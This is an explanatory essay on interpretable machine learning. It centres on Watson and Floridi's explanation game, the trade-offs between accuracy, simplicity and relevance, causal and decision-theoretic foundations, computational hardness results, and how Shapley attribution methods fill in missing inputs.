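# Explanation as a trade-off between accuracy, simplicity and relevance in interpretable machine learning

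## What are these frameworks for, and what ideas do they rest on?

Interpretable machine learning is the study of how to make the behaviour of trained models understandable to people. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, hospitals use them to suggest diagnoses, and some American courts use them to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The people affected often want to know why the model gave its answer. Researchers have built many tools for explaining these answers, but have had more trouble saying what makes one explanation better than another.

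In some frameworks, an explanation must be true to the model, simple enough to understand, and useful to the person who asked for it. These goals can conflict, so explaining becomes a search for good trade-offs. In *The Explanation Game*, Watson and Floridi present this search as an idealised game in which Bob, who can query the model, tries to explain one of its outputs to Alice, who has a decision to make.

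The conflict between accuracy and simplicity is clearest in an extreme case. Suppose a neural network labels a photograph "cat" and Alice asks why. Bob writes out the network's complete formula, about a hundred layers with a million parameters each. No explanation could be more accurate, because the formula is the model. But to use it, Alice would have to do the arithmetic herself, and she would only get the label she already had. If Bob tells her instead that the network responds to pointed ears, she can at least guess how it will label the next photograph, though she will wrongly expect it to label some foxes as cats.

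Courts have faced the same problem. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment, and the customer went to court to learn how the assessment worked. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, states that merely handing over the algorithm is not concise or intelligible enough, but that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* reports that a detailed step-by-step description is not concise or intelligible enough either.

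No method can entirely remove the conflict between accuracy and simplicity. Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that an explanation that matched the model everywhere would equal the model, so the original would be unnecessary. Rao (2025) turns this into a theorem in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. Rao measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that computes it (its Kolmogorov complexity), and proves that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. If the simpler function agreed with the model everywhere, its program would also compute the model, so the model would be just as simple. But the theorem guarantees a difference on only one input, so an explanation could still be a thousandth as long as the model and err only once in a million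 cases.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, relate the length of an explanation to the difficulty of the task. They add the logarithm of the system's perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a language model predicts, to the length of a completely faithful explanation. Apart from small terms, the sum cannot fall below the average length of the shortest program that turns an input into the right output. So a completely faithful explanation of a system that does a complex task well has to be long. The bound is informative for systems that write text or draw pictures, but it rules out almost nothing for a model that answers only yes or no, because a program that prints one word is short whatever the question. Both theorems apply only to perfectly faithful explanations, so researchers have to measure how much accuracy is lost in practice for a given amount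 of simplicity.

### One prediction or the whole model

A supervised model is a function that a learning algorithm produces from examples. Each example pairs some inputs *x* with a known outcome *y*. For a past borrower, the inputs might be income, debts and postcode, and the outcome might be whether the borrower repaid. The algorithm searches for a function *f* whose outputs are close to the known outcomes, and the test of *f* is how well it predicts cases outside those examples.

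An explanation of this target model has to match *f*, whether or not *f* is correct. If a bank's model refuses loans to people who have a 7 in their phone number, an accurate explanation includes that rule, even though the digit is a bad way to predict who repays loans.

Alice may want to know why the model refused her, or how it treats applicants in general. The first question calls for a local explanation, which only has to match the model on inputs close to hers. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced the explanation method LIME, treats this local faithfulness as the minimum requirement for an explanation. The second question calls for a global explanation, which has to match the model across all its inputs. Local explanations can be much simpler, as Rao also argues, for roughly the same reason that a short stretch of a curve looks straight. But Alice can't use one to draw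 reliable conclusions about applicants unlike her, and someone has to decide which inputs count as close.

Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview* also separates models that are interpretable by design from post-hoc methods, which an analyst applies to an existing model. A readable model, such as a short list of rules, is a single function that people can inspect directly. A post-hoc method usually adds a second function, the explanation model *g*, whose outputs may differ from those of the original model *f*. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin objects to this approach and would train a readable model instead. An explanation model may be wrong in, say, 10% of cases, and even one that nearly always agrees with the original may rely on different inputs. The trade-off frameworks mostly address post-hoc methods.

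Three kinds of post-hoc explanation come up constantly:

- A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to one output, so that a refused applicant might see a large negative number beside "debt" and a small positive one beside "income". LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods for computing such numbers.
- A rule list is a series of if–then statements that the reader tries in order, stopping at the first one that fits. It can express combinations, such as "low income and a recent default", that a plain sum of contributions misses.
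- A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the input that would have changed the output. "With 3,000 more in annual income, you would have got the loan" is one.

### Comparing explanations that have several scores

When an explanation has more than one score, "better" needs a definition, and the frameworks use one from economics. One option Pareto-dominates another if it is better on at least one goal and worse on none. In symbols, if options *a* and *b* have scores $a_i$ and $b_i$ on goal *i*, and lower is better, then *a* dominates *b* when $a_i \le b_i$ for every goal *i* and $a_j < b_j$ for at least one goal *j*. The Pareto frontier is the set of options that no available option dominates.

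Here are five invented explanations of a bank's lending model. Error is the share of applicants for whom the explanation gives a different result from the model, and length is the number of conditions or parameters the reader must take in.

| Explanation | Error | Length | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule about income | 18% | 1 | Yes |
| List of three rules | 9% | 3 | Yes |
| Weighted sum of five inputs | 12% | 5 | No: the rule list beats it on both scores |
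| Decision tree with twelve conditions | 4% | 12 | Yes |
| The model's full formula | 0% | 1,000,000 | Yes |

The comparison eliminates only the weighted sum. It cannot rank the single rule against the decision tree, because that ranking depends on how much extra error is acceptable in exchange for a shorter explanation. An explanation can also be on the frontier without being good. The full formula is there only because no other explanation reaches zero error.

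The choice of goals also affects which explanations are on the frontier. Suppose the applicant wants to know whether paying off a credit card would help her, and only the weighted sum and the full formula include debt. Adding relevance as a third score returns the weighted sum to the frontier, because the rule list no longer beats it on every score.

### Causes, interventions and what-if questions

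Alice wants to know what her refusal depended on. This is a question about causes, which an error rate doesn't answer because it only measures how often an explanation and a model disagree. The explanation game takes its account of causes from interventionism, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the philosopher James Woodward and others developed. On this view, *X* causes *Y* if some intervention on *X* alone would change *Y* or the probabilities of its values.

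A structural causal model makes the idea exact. It consists of exogenous variables *U*, whose values come from outside the model; endogenous variables *V*, whose values the model determines; and functions *F*, which compute each endogenous variable from its causes. The simplest version for a lending model has an arrow from each input to the output, with *f* as the function. An intervention, written do(*X* = *x*), sets the variable *X* to a chosen value *x* and leaves unchanged every other variable that *X* does not affect.

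Intervening differs from observing. Applicants with high incomes tend to live in certain postcodes, so an analyst who compares rich applicants with poor ones is also comparing postcodes and cannot tell which of the two affected the output. If she changes the income in one applicant's file, keeps the postcode and runs the model again, any change in the output comes from income. Watson and Floridi point out that this takes almost no effort with a trained model, whereas a similar experiment on patients or an economy may be slow, expensive or dangerous.

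The result depends on which variables the analyst includes. If race is not an input, changing race does not change the output. If the analyst adds an arrow from race to postcode, the same intervention changes the postcode, which may change the decision. But that arrow represents a claim about society, which querying the bank's model cannot confirm.

Woodward (1997) held that a good explanation shows how the outcome would have differed had conditions differed. He called the questions such an explanation answers "what-if-things-had-been-different questions", or w-questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a long charged wire. Coulomb's law explains the strength of the field around the wire and lets a physicist work out what the field would be if somebody bent the wire into a loop. The explanation leaves out the wire's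 colour because repainting the wire would not change the field.

Woodward later put the requirements as three conditions, which Watson and Floridi adopt. In plain words:

1. The explanation's general claims are true, at least approximately, and so are the particular facts it cites.
2. According to the explanation, setting the inputs to their actual values produces the outcome that occurred.
3. For at least one other setting of the inputs, the explanation correctly gives a different outcome.

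The third condition excludes irrelevant causes. Suppose a man takes birth-control pills and does not get pregnant. People who take the pills rarely get pregnant, so his case fits the generalisation, but he would not have got pregnant without them either.

Bob's hundred-layer formula meets all three conditions. If the cat is replaced with a dog, the formula correctly gives "dog", and it answers every other what-if question about the network too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Franklin-Hall and Weslake raise a general form of this problem. They object that if answering more w-questions makes an explanation better, the most detailed explanation is always the best. Woodward has replied, but the explanation game can leave the dispute open because it uses his conditions to define accuracy and adds simplicity as a separate goal.

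### Beliefs, choices and the value of information

Relevance needs a different tool, because it depends on what Alice might do. She may be deciding whether to sue the bank, or whether to trust an unexpected diagnosis. Decision theory describes such a choice with a set of actions, a set of possible states of the world, and a utility for each pair of the two. Watson and Floridi illustrate it with a man named Jones, who is wondering whether to pack an umbrella:

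| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 1 | −1 |
| No umbrella | −2 | 0 |

The expected utility of an action *a* is the average of its utilities, with each state *c* weighted by its probability:

$$EU(a) = \sum_c P(c)\,u(a,c)$$

If Jones puts the chance of rain at 50%, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.5(1) + 0.5(−1) = 0 and going without has 0.5(−2) + 0.5(0) = −1, so he should take it. A weather report then lowers his estimate to 10%. Taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.1(1) + 0.9(−1) = −0.8 and going without has 0.1(−2) + 0.9(0) = −0.2, so he should leave it at home. His preferences have stayed the same. The better choice changes at a 25% chance of rain, where the two actions have equal expected utility.

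Bayes's theorem says how far a piece of evidence *E* should move a belief:

$$P(c \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid c)\,P(c)}{P(E)}$$

Suppose the forecaster predicts dry weather before 90% of dry days and before 10% of rainy ones. If Jones starts from even odds, a dry forecast lowers his probability of rain to 0.1 × 0.5 / 0.5, the 10% in the example. A forecast of rain would raise it to 90%.

The value of information is what Jones gains, on average, by hearing the forecast before he chooses. With *s* for each forecast he might hear:

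$$VOI = \sum_s P(s)\,\max_a EU(a \mid s) \;-\; \max_a EU(a)$$

Jones hears each forecast half the time. After "dry" his best option is worth −0.2, and after "rain" it is worth 0.8, for an average of 0.3. Without the forecast his best option is worth 0, so the forecast is worth 0.3 to him. A vaguer forecaster, who could only move his probability of rain to 40% or 60%, would be worth nothing, since he would pack the umbrella either way.

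After hearing the "dry" forecast, Jones has an expected value of −0.2, which is less than the 0 he expected beforehand. He is still better off for having heard it, because carrying the umbrella, as he would otherwise have done, now has an expected value of −0.8. An explanation can help Alice in the same way. On this measure, its value depends on the better choices it might lead her to make, so an accurate, simple explanation that could not change her choice is worth nothing.

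### Three uses of explanation

Watson and Floridi name three reasons people seek explanations, the first of which is auditing. Lenders, universities and courts have used models to judge people, and a regulator or an applicant may want to test whether a model discriminates by race or gender.

Validating means checking that a model works for the right reasons. Watson and Floridi describe an image classifier for farm animals that scored 100% on its training pictures and then mislabelled every horse in a later test. In the training set, all the horse pictures and no others had a small watermark in one corner, and the classifier had learned to identify horses by it. An explanation that pointed to the watermark would have exposed the fault before the test.

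The third use, discovering, means learning about the world by explaining a model. If a model predicts the course of a poorly understood disease very well, an explanation of the model may suggest what drives the disease. This works only if the model has picked up something real, so it depends on validation. Watson and Floridi cite breast-cancer research from the early 2000s, which linked patterns of gene activity to patients' outcomes and BRCA1 mutations to an especially aggressive form of the disease. That research used clustering, survival analysis and other statistical techniques, so it is good evidence that biomolecular data hold such signals but weaker evidence that explaining a trained model is the way to find them.

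## How does the explanation game work, and what does it guarantee?

In the explanation game, Bob tries to help Alice learn to predict the target model *f* herself, for inputs close to the one she asked about and within some margin of error. Watson and Floridi, who published the game in the philosophy journal *Synthese* in 2020, assume that Alice ranks her options consistently, updates her beliefs by Bayes's theorem and picks the action with the highest expected utility, as far as her limited mental resources allow. They also assume that Bob can query the model at little or no cost and has no interests of his own.

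One of their examples uses MNIST, a widely used collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Suppose a model trained on these images classifies a "1" as a "7", and Alice, who has to decide whether to use the model, asks why.

### What Alice and Bob bring

Alice has to supply six things. The details here fill out the digit example with invented hypotheses and numbers:

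- A contrast, meaning the outcome she expected or wanted instead. Hers is "1". Bob needs to know this because "the image has no closed loops" may explain why the model did not output "8", but it doesn't help her understand why the model missed the "1".
- A level of abstraction, meaning the kind of variable she wants the explanation to use. She would rather hear about strokes and curves than about 784 pixels.
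- A set of actions. She can deploy the model or hold it back.
- Causal hypotheses about what the output depended on. Perhaps a stray stroke across the middle of the digit caused it, or perhaps the slanting flag at the top did.
- A prior probability for each hypothesis. She gives each of them 50%.
- A utility for each pair of action and hypothesis. Deploying the model is worth 2 to her if the stray stroke was the cause, because few people write a "1" with one, and −6 if the flag was, because many people do. Holding the model back is worth 0 either way.

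With these numbers, deploying has an expected utility of 0.5(2) + 0.5(−6) = −2, so without an explanation she would hold the model back.

Bob brings one or more candidate algorithms for building explanations, such as rule lists or weighted sums with a few terms. He also needs a loss function, which measures how far an explanation's output is from the model's, and a kernel, which gives an input more weight the closer it is to Alice's. If he drops the kernel, he gets a global explanation.

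### A round of the game

A round goes like this:

1. Bob rewrites the problem in new variables. He replaces the 784 pixels with a few descriptions, such as "has a middle stroke" and "length of flag", and he replaces the ten possible outputs with two, "1" and "not 1". Watson and Floridi write this mapping as *ψ*.
2. He makes many variations on Alice's image, runs the model on each, and records the results in the new variables.
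3. He uses one of his algorithms to fit an explanation model *g* to these records, and works out how often *g* goes wrong.
4. Alice asks *g* what-if questions. What would the output be if the middle stroke were missing? Formally she asks for the expected output under an intervention, $E[Y' \mid do(X'_j = x')]$, where $X'_j$ is one of the new variables and $Y'$ is the new output. Bob gives her the answer together with *g*'s error rate.
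5. When she has asked enough questions, she builds her own model *h*, which predicts what *g* will answer.
6. She treats what she has learned about *g* and *h* as evidence, updates the probabilities of her hypotheses, and finds the action with the highest expected utility.

They repeat steps 2 to 6 for each of Bob's algorithms. If they want different variables, they start a new round with a new mapping. This choice is important because Alice can't query *g* about the flag if Bob leaves it out of his variables.

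To apply Bayes's theorem in step 6, Alice must know how probable the evidence would be under each hypothesis. Her list does not include these probabilities, and Watson and Floridi do not say where she gets them. In their one worked calculation, about a bank, they stipulate that an explanation raises her confidence from 50% to 90%.

### Three scores and a box

Each explanation gets three scores, and lower is better on all of them:

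$$\text{inaccuracy} = R_{emp}(g, Z_f)$$

$$\text{complexity} = R_{emp}(h, Z_g)$$

$$\text{irrelevance} = -E[u(a^*, C) \mid E]$$

The empirical risk, $R_{emp}$, is the average loss over a sample. $Z_f$ pairs inputs with the target model's outputs, so inaccuracy is *g*'s average error against *f*. $Z_g$ pairs inputs with *g*'s outputs, so complexity is Alice's average error against *g*. In the irrelevance score, *E* inside the brackets is the evidence, *C* represents Alice's hypotheses and *a\** is her best action once she has the evidence. The minus sign is there only so that lower scores are better, as they are for inaccuracy and complexity.

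Watson and Floridi have Bob measure inaccuracy in the model's original terms by running the mapping backwards. He can't do this in the digit example, because "not 1" could be any of nine digits. Instead, he can translate the model's outputs into the new terms before comparing.

The players also set a limit on each score, written *ε*₁, *ε*₂ and *ε*₃, which says how much error, complexity and irrelevance they can tolerate. If the three scores are the axes of a space, the limits mark out a box, and Watson and Floridi call any explanation inside it satisfactory. Suppose Alice will accept an error of at most 5%, a complexity of at most 5% and an irrelevance no higher than −1, and that Bob's algorithms give these results:

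| Explanation | Inaccuracy | Complexity | Probability of "stray stroke" afterwards | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule | 12% | 1% | 80% | −0.4 |
| Three rules | 6% | 4% | 90% | −1.2 |
| Weighted sum of eight features | 4% | 15% | 85% | −0.8 |

The irrelevance of the three rules, for example, comes from the expected utility of deploying, 0.9(2) + 0.1(−6) = 1.2.

All three explanations are on the Pareto frontier, because each has the best score in one column, but none is in the box. The single rule is too inaccurate, the weighted sum is too hard for Alice to predict, and the three rules miss the error limit by one percentage point. The whole frontier can lie outside the box because Alice sets the limits by what she wants, while the frontier depends on the model and what Bob has tried. Alice can relax a limit, in this case by accepting an error of 6%, or start another round with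 different inputs.

Bob's stated aim is for Alice to predict *f*. The scores bound how well she does this, but none of them measures it. If *g* disagrees with *f* on 6% of the test images and Alice disagrees with *g* on 4% of them, she can disagree with *f* on at most 10%. With only two possible outputs, her disagreement with *f* could be as low as 2%, because some of her mistakes about *g* could cancel *g*'s mistakes about *f*. These bounds hold only if Bob uses the same images, with the same weights, for both measurements.

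### Why a model should be easier to explain than nature

Watson and Floridi expect the game to go better than ordinary scientific explanation because they think trained models are complete (only the inputs affect the output), precise (the same input always gives the same output) and forthcoming (the model returns an output for any well-formed query, usually quickly and with few resources).

Completeness does not help when Alice's question is about something outside the model. Suppose she suspects a lender of using postcode as a proxy for race. Bob cannot learn how the two are related by querying the model, so he has to find outside data and train an auxiliary model *g′* that estimates race from postcode and the other inputs. Watson and Floridi acknowledge that this means he has to start over, and any mistakes he makes will carry over into the explanation. The game therefore loses much of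 its advantage in discrimination cases, which are among the main reasons people want models explained.

There are exceptions to the other two properties too. Some statistical models make predictions by random sampling, so repeating a query can give a different answer, though the averages stabilise as the number of draws grows. Trade secrecy can stop a model from being forthcoming. American courts used a proprietary model called COMPAS to predict reoffending. When the news organisation ProPublica investigated it in 2016, its reporters had to work from records of defendants' scores. Other researchers later analysed the same data and reached different conclusions about how much COMPAS relied on race. Direct queries would have shown which inputs changed a defendant's score, but not how far those inputs were proxies for race.

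### The conditions for convergence

According to Watson and Floridi, the players will almost surely (that is, with probability 1) converge on a Pareto frontier if three conditions hold:

1. The classes of functions from which Bob and Alice choose *g* and *h* have finite VC dimension.
2. Every what-if question has a uniquely identifiable answer.
3. Alice is rational and updates her beliefs consistently.

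The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension measures how flexible a class of functions is. A class of yes/no functions shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling those points "yes" or "no", some function in the class gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. For example, the class of all rules of the form "approve if income is above *t*" has VC dimension 1. With one applicant, a low *t* approves her and a high *t* refuses her, so the class shatters one point. With two applicants, no *t* approves the poorer one and refuses the richer one, so the class can't shatter two points. Rule lists of unlimited length can match any labelling of any number of applicants with different incomes, so their VC dimension is infinite.

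If Bob's class has infinite VC dimension, it can perfectly fit some samples of every size, whatever outputs *f* gives on them, so a close fit does not guarantee that *g* will match *f* elsewhere. If the dimension is finite, every function's error on the sample approaches its true error as the sample grows, so the function that does best on the sample will be close to the best in the class. The remaining gap is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so Bob needs about four times as many queries to halve it.

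The VC condition helps Bob choose well within a class, but even the best function in the class may be poor. Single-threshold rules, for example, have a VC dimension of 1 but would explain an image classifier poorly. Bob also doesn't need the condition to score an explanation he has already built. He can test it on fresh queries, and by the law of large numbers, the average error on them will approach the true error as their number grows, however flexible the class was.

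An answer is identifiable if the data and the causal assumptions together allow only one value for it. When Alice asks about the model's own inputs, Bob can change the input and see what happens. This is less straightforward if he has redefined the variables, say from pixels to strokes, because he can erase a middle stroke by changing the pixels in many ways, and the model may respond differently to each. Questions about outside variables are harder still. If an unrecorded factor, such as family wealth, affects both an applicant's education and her postcode, data on education and postcode alone cannot show how much one affects the other. Watson and Floridi use a general test from Pearl and another computer scientist, Jin Tian: a variable's effects on all the others are identifiable if and only if no chain of hidden common causes connects it to something it directly affects.

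The condition on Alice ensures that at least one action has the highest expected utility, so the irrelevance score is well defined. She will tend to choose the right action if her probabilities are well calibrated, meaning things she considers 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

Even if all three conditions hold, a round can end with an explanation that the players could improve without changing their inputs, contrary to Watson and Floridi's conclusion. In step 3, Bob fits *g* only to minimise error, and he keeps one explanation from each class. If two functions in a class tie for the lowest error, nothing makes him pick the one that is easier for Alice or more useful to her, so he may keep an explanation that the other dominates. Such ties are plausible. In Watson and Floridi's bank example, a rule about wealth and a rule about race are equally accurate and simple, but only the second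 gives Alice a reason to sue.

Even without ties, the players can only find the frontier of the explanations they have tried. With five algorithms, Bob has at most five points per round, and a slightly less accurate but much simpler rule list from the same class never gets a score. He could partly fix this by treating "lists of one rule", "lists of two rules" and so on as separate classes. That would give him a range of trade-offs between error and length, but he would still find relevant explanations only by luck.

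### Does a round finish in polynomial time?

Watson and Floridi also say that convergence takes polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Increasing the number of variables, *d*, from 10 to 100 multiplies *d*² by 100, which a computer can usually handle, but it multiplies 2<sup>*d*</sup> by about 10<sup>27</sup>, which is too much for any computer.

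A round takes polynomial time if all its subroutines do. Watson and Floridi identify the mapping as the only step that might be NP-hard. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists think none exists. If Bob considered every subset of *d* inputs as a possible set of variables for the explanation, he would have 2<sup>*d*</sup> mappings to try, or about 10<sup>236</sup> for the 784 pixels of a digit. The full number is even larger, because a variable can also combine many pixels, as "has a middle stroke" does. Watson and Floridi accept that Bob needs some principled way to narrow the choice, and that it will depend on the context. Their guarantee therefore applies only after someone has supplied a good mapping.

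But fitting *g* can be NP-hard too. In *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard*, Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010) studied halfspaces, which are classifiers that compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. Suppose a simple conjunction, such as "has a flag and has no base line", correctly labels 99% of the examples. A halfspace can express any conjunction, so some halfspace is also 99% correct. The paper proves that it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that is correct on even 51%, although giving every example the same label, or giving every example the opposite label, is correct on at least 50%. The result still holds if 99% is replaced by any percentage below 100 and 51% by any percentage above 50. It also covers decision lists, a basic kind of rule list. Sparse linear models and rule lists are the two options that Watson and Floridi suggest for Bob.

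Unlike the learners in that proof, Bob can choose which inputs to query, but this does not make his task easy in general. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023), in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*, considered a learner who can query a function freely and wants the smallest decision tree that represents it. They mention using such a learner to turn an accurate but inscrutable model into a readable one, which is very close to what Bob does. Their proof starts from the NP-hard problem of finding a small set of points that touches every line in a network. They turn each network into a function that has a small decision tree only if the network has a small set of such points, so anyone who could find small trees quickly could also solve the network problem quickly.

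Their theorem still applies if the tree may be wrong on a small fixed share of inputs and the learner can read the function's full description, so seeing inside the black box would not make Bob's search easy. *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) extends the hardness result to trees that only have to be near the smallest possible size.

According to *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning*, researchers have known since 1976 that one version of the problem is NP-hard, and they have studied it extensively since.

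These theorems apply to learners who must give their answer in a particular form. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) points out that there were no comparable NP-hardness results for halfspaces when learners may output any kind of function. An engineer who only wants good predictions can use any kind of function, but Bob has to give Alice one she can read.

The theorems are also about the worst case, and Bob has several ways around them. He can choose an easier target, such as the weighted sum with the smallest squared error, which a computer finds quickly. He can use a fast method that usually finds a good tree but doesn't guarantee the best one. Or he can consider only very short explanations. With 50 yes/no features, there are 156,800 conjunctions of exactly three conditions, and a laptop can check them all. Koch and colleagues also cite an almost-polynomial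 algorithm for finding small trees when every combination of yes/no features is equally likely. Bob chooses the queries, so he could arrange this, but his error score would then count many combinations that never occur in real images.

Each round can be fast, and for some classes it can also find the most accurate explanation. For rule lists and trees of any substantial size, Bob generally has to give up either speed or the most accurate explanation. Almost-sure convergence describes what happens as the sample grows without limit, so after a finite number of queries Bob can promise only that he is probably close.

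### Is the game too idealised?

Watson and Floridi anticipate the objection that they ask too much of Alice. If she could state her hypotheses, probabilities and utilities and update them all perfectly, she might not need much help with a black box.

Part of Watson and Floridi's reply is that idealisation is normal in science. Physicists use frictionless planes and geneticists use infinite populations. This is a fair defence of the game as a definition of a good explanation, but a weaker defence of the guarantee. Physicists can add friction back in and calculate its effect, while Watson and Floridi offer no such correction for an Alice who reasons imperfectly. A real Alice would also tire of asking questions, and even if she predicted *g* correctly 20 times out of 20, her true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

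They also argue that the demands are more realistic than they look. Someone who asks for an explanation often has an alternative outcome in mind, a decision to make and a suspicion about the cause. She can try several priors and levels of abstraction, and add new hypotheses in later rounds. They seem right about the alternative outcome and the decision. But they add that she can derive her utilities by ranking the pairs of actions and outcomes, and a ranking is not enough, because she also has to say how much worse one outcome is than another. In the digit example, Alice most prefers to deploy if the stroke was the cause, then to hold back, then to deploy if the flag was. Her utilities are 2, 0 and −6. If the explanation leaves her 70% confident that it was the stroke, deploying has an expected utility of −0.4 and she should hold back. If the worst utility were −2 instead, her ranking would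 be the same, but deploying would have an expected utility of 0.8 and she should deploy.

Their last reply is that "Alice" and "Bob" could each be a team of people and software, limited only by what computers can feasibly calculate. This makes the updating and the long series of questions plausible, but it creates a problem for the complexity score. If Alice includes software, she can copy the target model's full formula and predict its output without error. Bob's hundred-layer formula for the cat classifier would then score perfectly on both accuracy and simplicity, even though no person on the team would understand it any better. The reply works only if the software helps with nothing but probabilities and utilities, and a person still does the predicting in step 5.

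### Does it go on forever?

The other objection is that the game never really ends. Alice and Bob together form a new model, which takes an input and returns Alice's prediction. A second Alice could ask a second Bob to explain that model, and so on without limit.

Watson and Floridi answer that each game ends when its own Alice has her scores and her best action. Other people may ask for explanations of the result, but the first explanation does not depend on the later ones. Watson and Floridi compare a series of such games to the party game of telephone, in which each person who passes on a message garbles it a little more. If each team introduces errors on 10% of yes/no cases, independently of the others, the fifth team's predictions will differ from the original model's about a third of the time. A later Alice who wants to understand the original model should query it directly.

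This is a good answer to the regress they describe, but the game contains a more ordinary one. When Alice's question involves race and Bob trains the auxiliary model *g′* to estimate it, Watson and Floridi see no obvious need for *g′* to be intelligible, so long as it predicts well. Alice may then get an explanation that rests on a second black box. If she means to use that explanation in court, the lender's lawyers will ask how *g′* works. She could ask for further rounds to explain it, which would have their own errors, but the game has no rule for when she should.

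### Whose side is Bob on?

Watson and Floridi assume that Bob has no interests of his own, but they plan to relax this assumption. They suggest one version in which he has his own utility function and another in which a third player, Carol, competes with him to offer Alice better explanations.

In practice, the explainer is often the bank, or a company the bank pays. A self-interested Bob could mislead Alice without lying. He picks the variables, the algorithms and the kernel, so he could leave race out of the mapping and give Alice an accurate and simple explanation in terms of her finances. He also reports the error rates. Alice could catch a false report if she could query the model on her own, but she would need to know which questions to ask, and that is much of what she wanted Bob's help with.

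## What must an explanation be accurate about?

In the explanation game, accuracy measures how closely Bob's explanation model matches the target model. But people also use "accuracy" to mean how well the target model predicts the world, or how well an explanation describes the system behind the data, such as a disease or a labour market.

Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, describes a case in which an explanation can be accurate about a model but misleading about the world. Researchers trained a neural network to estimate pneumonia patients' risk of death, so that a hospital could decide whom to treat first. The network predicted better than its competitors, but it gave patients with asthma a low risk because doctors already sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra attention lowered their death rate. It is accurate to say that asthma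 lowers the risk the network predicts, but a hospital that concluded that asthma protects people from pneumonia would be wrong, and might send patients with asthma home.

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) gave an early statement of the first two kinds of accuracy in *Interpretable machine learning*. Their "predictive accuracy" is how well the model captures the relationships in the data. As well as good average accuracy, they say, the model should not make its errors mainly on one class of cases, and it should not change much when retrained on slightly less data. "Descriptive accuracy" is how well an interpretation method captures what the model has learned. Their third criterion, relevancy, is whether an interpretation gives a particular audience insight into a chosen problem. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) uses these three criteria as the first tier of its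 evaluation framework.

Murdoch and colleagues say that predictive accuracy and descriptive accuracy often conflict, because complicated models can predict better but are harder to describe. Which matters more depends on the purpose. An auditor looking for unfairness may care more about descriptive accuracy, because she needs a faithful account of the model even if the model is bad.

The asthma explanation does well on both predictive and descriptive accuracy. This is consistent with the framework, because Murdoch and colleagues leave causal claims to a separate field, and asthmatics did die less often in the data. But a doctor who hears that asthma lowers the risk of death may well take it as a claim about causes.

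### The model or the system

In Watson's main example, a highly accurate model diagnoses Jack with a rare disease. He has no symptoms, the treatment is dangerous, and neither he nor his doctor, Jill, understands the diagnosis. When Jack asks why, he may want to know what in the model led to this output, or what in his body caused the disease.

Suppose Jill lowers the heart rate in Jack's file, changes nothing else, and the model no longer gives the diagnosis. She has learned that the model's output depended on his heart rate, but not whether his heart rate plays any part in causing the disease, because it may only be a proxy for an unmeasured mechanism. A body with the lower heart rate and all of Jack's other readings may not even be biologically possible. These doubts remain however well the model predicts.

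Watson calls this problem ambiguous fidelity. Everyone wants explanations to be faithful, but few people say what they should be faithful to. He thinks this ambiguity underlies a long dispute about feature attributions.

### Filling in a missing input

Many attribution methods measure an input's contribution by comparing the model's output with and without it. Most models can't run with an input missing, so these methods have to replace it with another value.

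Suppose half of a bank's applicants have degrees, and 80% of those with degrees have high incomes, compared with 20% of those without. The bank's model receives each applicant's degree status and income but uses only income, giving a score of 1 to people with high incomes and 0 to everyone else. Alice has a degree and a high income, so she scores 1, while the average applicant scores 0.5. Bob wants to divide this difference of 0.5 between her two inputs.

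If he knows only her income, he knows her score. If he knows only that she has a degree, he has to fill in an income, and there are three common ways to do it:

- Marginal: he draws incomes from all applicants, for an average score of 0.5.
- Conditional: he draws them from applicants with degrees, for an average of 0.8.
- Interventional: he uses the incomes that applicants would have if someone gave them all degrees. If degrees raise incomes and nothing else links the two, the average is 0.8. If family wealth leads to both and degrees themselves do nothing, it is 0.5.

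Bob then reveals the two inputs one at a time, in both possible orders, and credits each with its average effect on the score. This average is the input's Shapley value, which SHAP estimates. With conditional filling, revealing the degree first raises the expected score by 0.3 and revealing it second changes nothing, so its Shapley value is 0.15.

| How Bob fills in income | Credit to degree | Credit to income |
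|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0.5 |
| Conditional | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Interventional, if degrees raise incomes | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Interventional, if family wealth leads to both | 0 | 0.5 |

The marginal numbers show which entries in Alice's file affect the model's output. The conditional numbers measure how much learning each fact about her would shift the score an observer expects her to get. The interventional numbers are useful to someone who is deciding whether to take a degree and wants to know how it would change her score.

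Researchers use "interventional" for two of these methods. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the relevant interventions are on the model's inputs. Editing the degree field in Alice's file does not change her income, so on their view an interventional method is a marginal one. They object to conditional filling because it can credit an input the model ignores. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, intervene on the world instead, as in the last two rows of the table, and call the results "causal".

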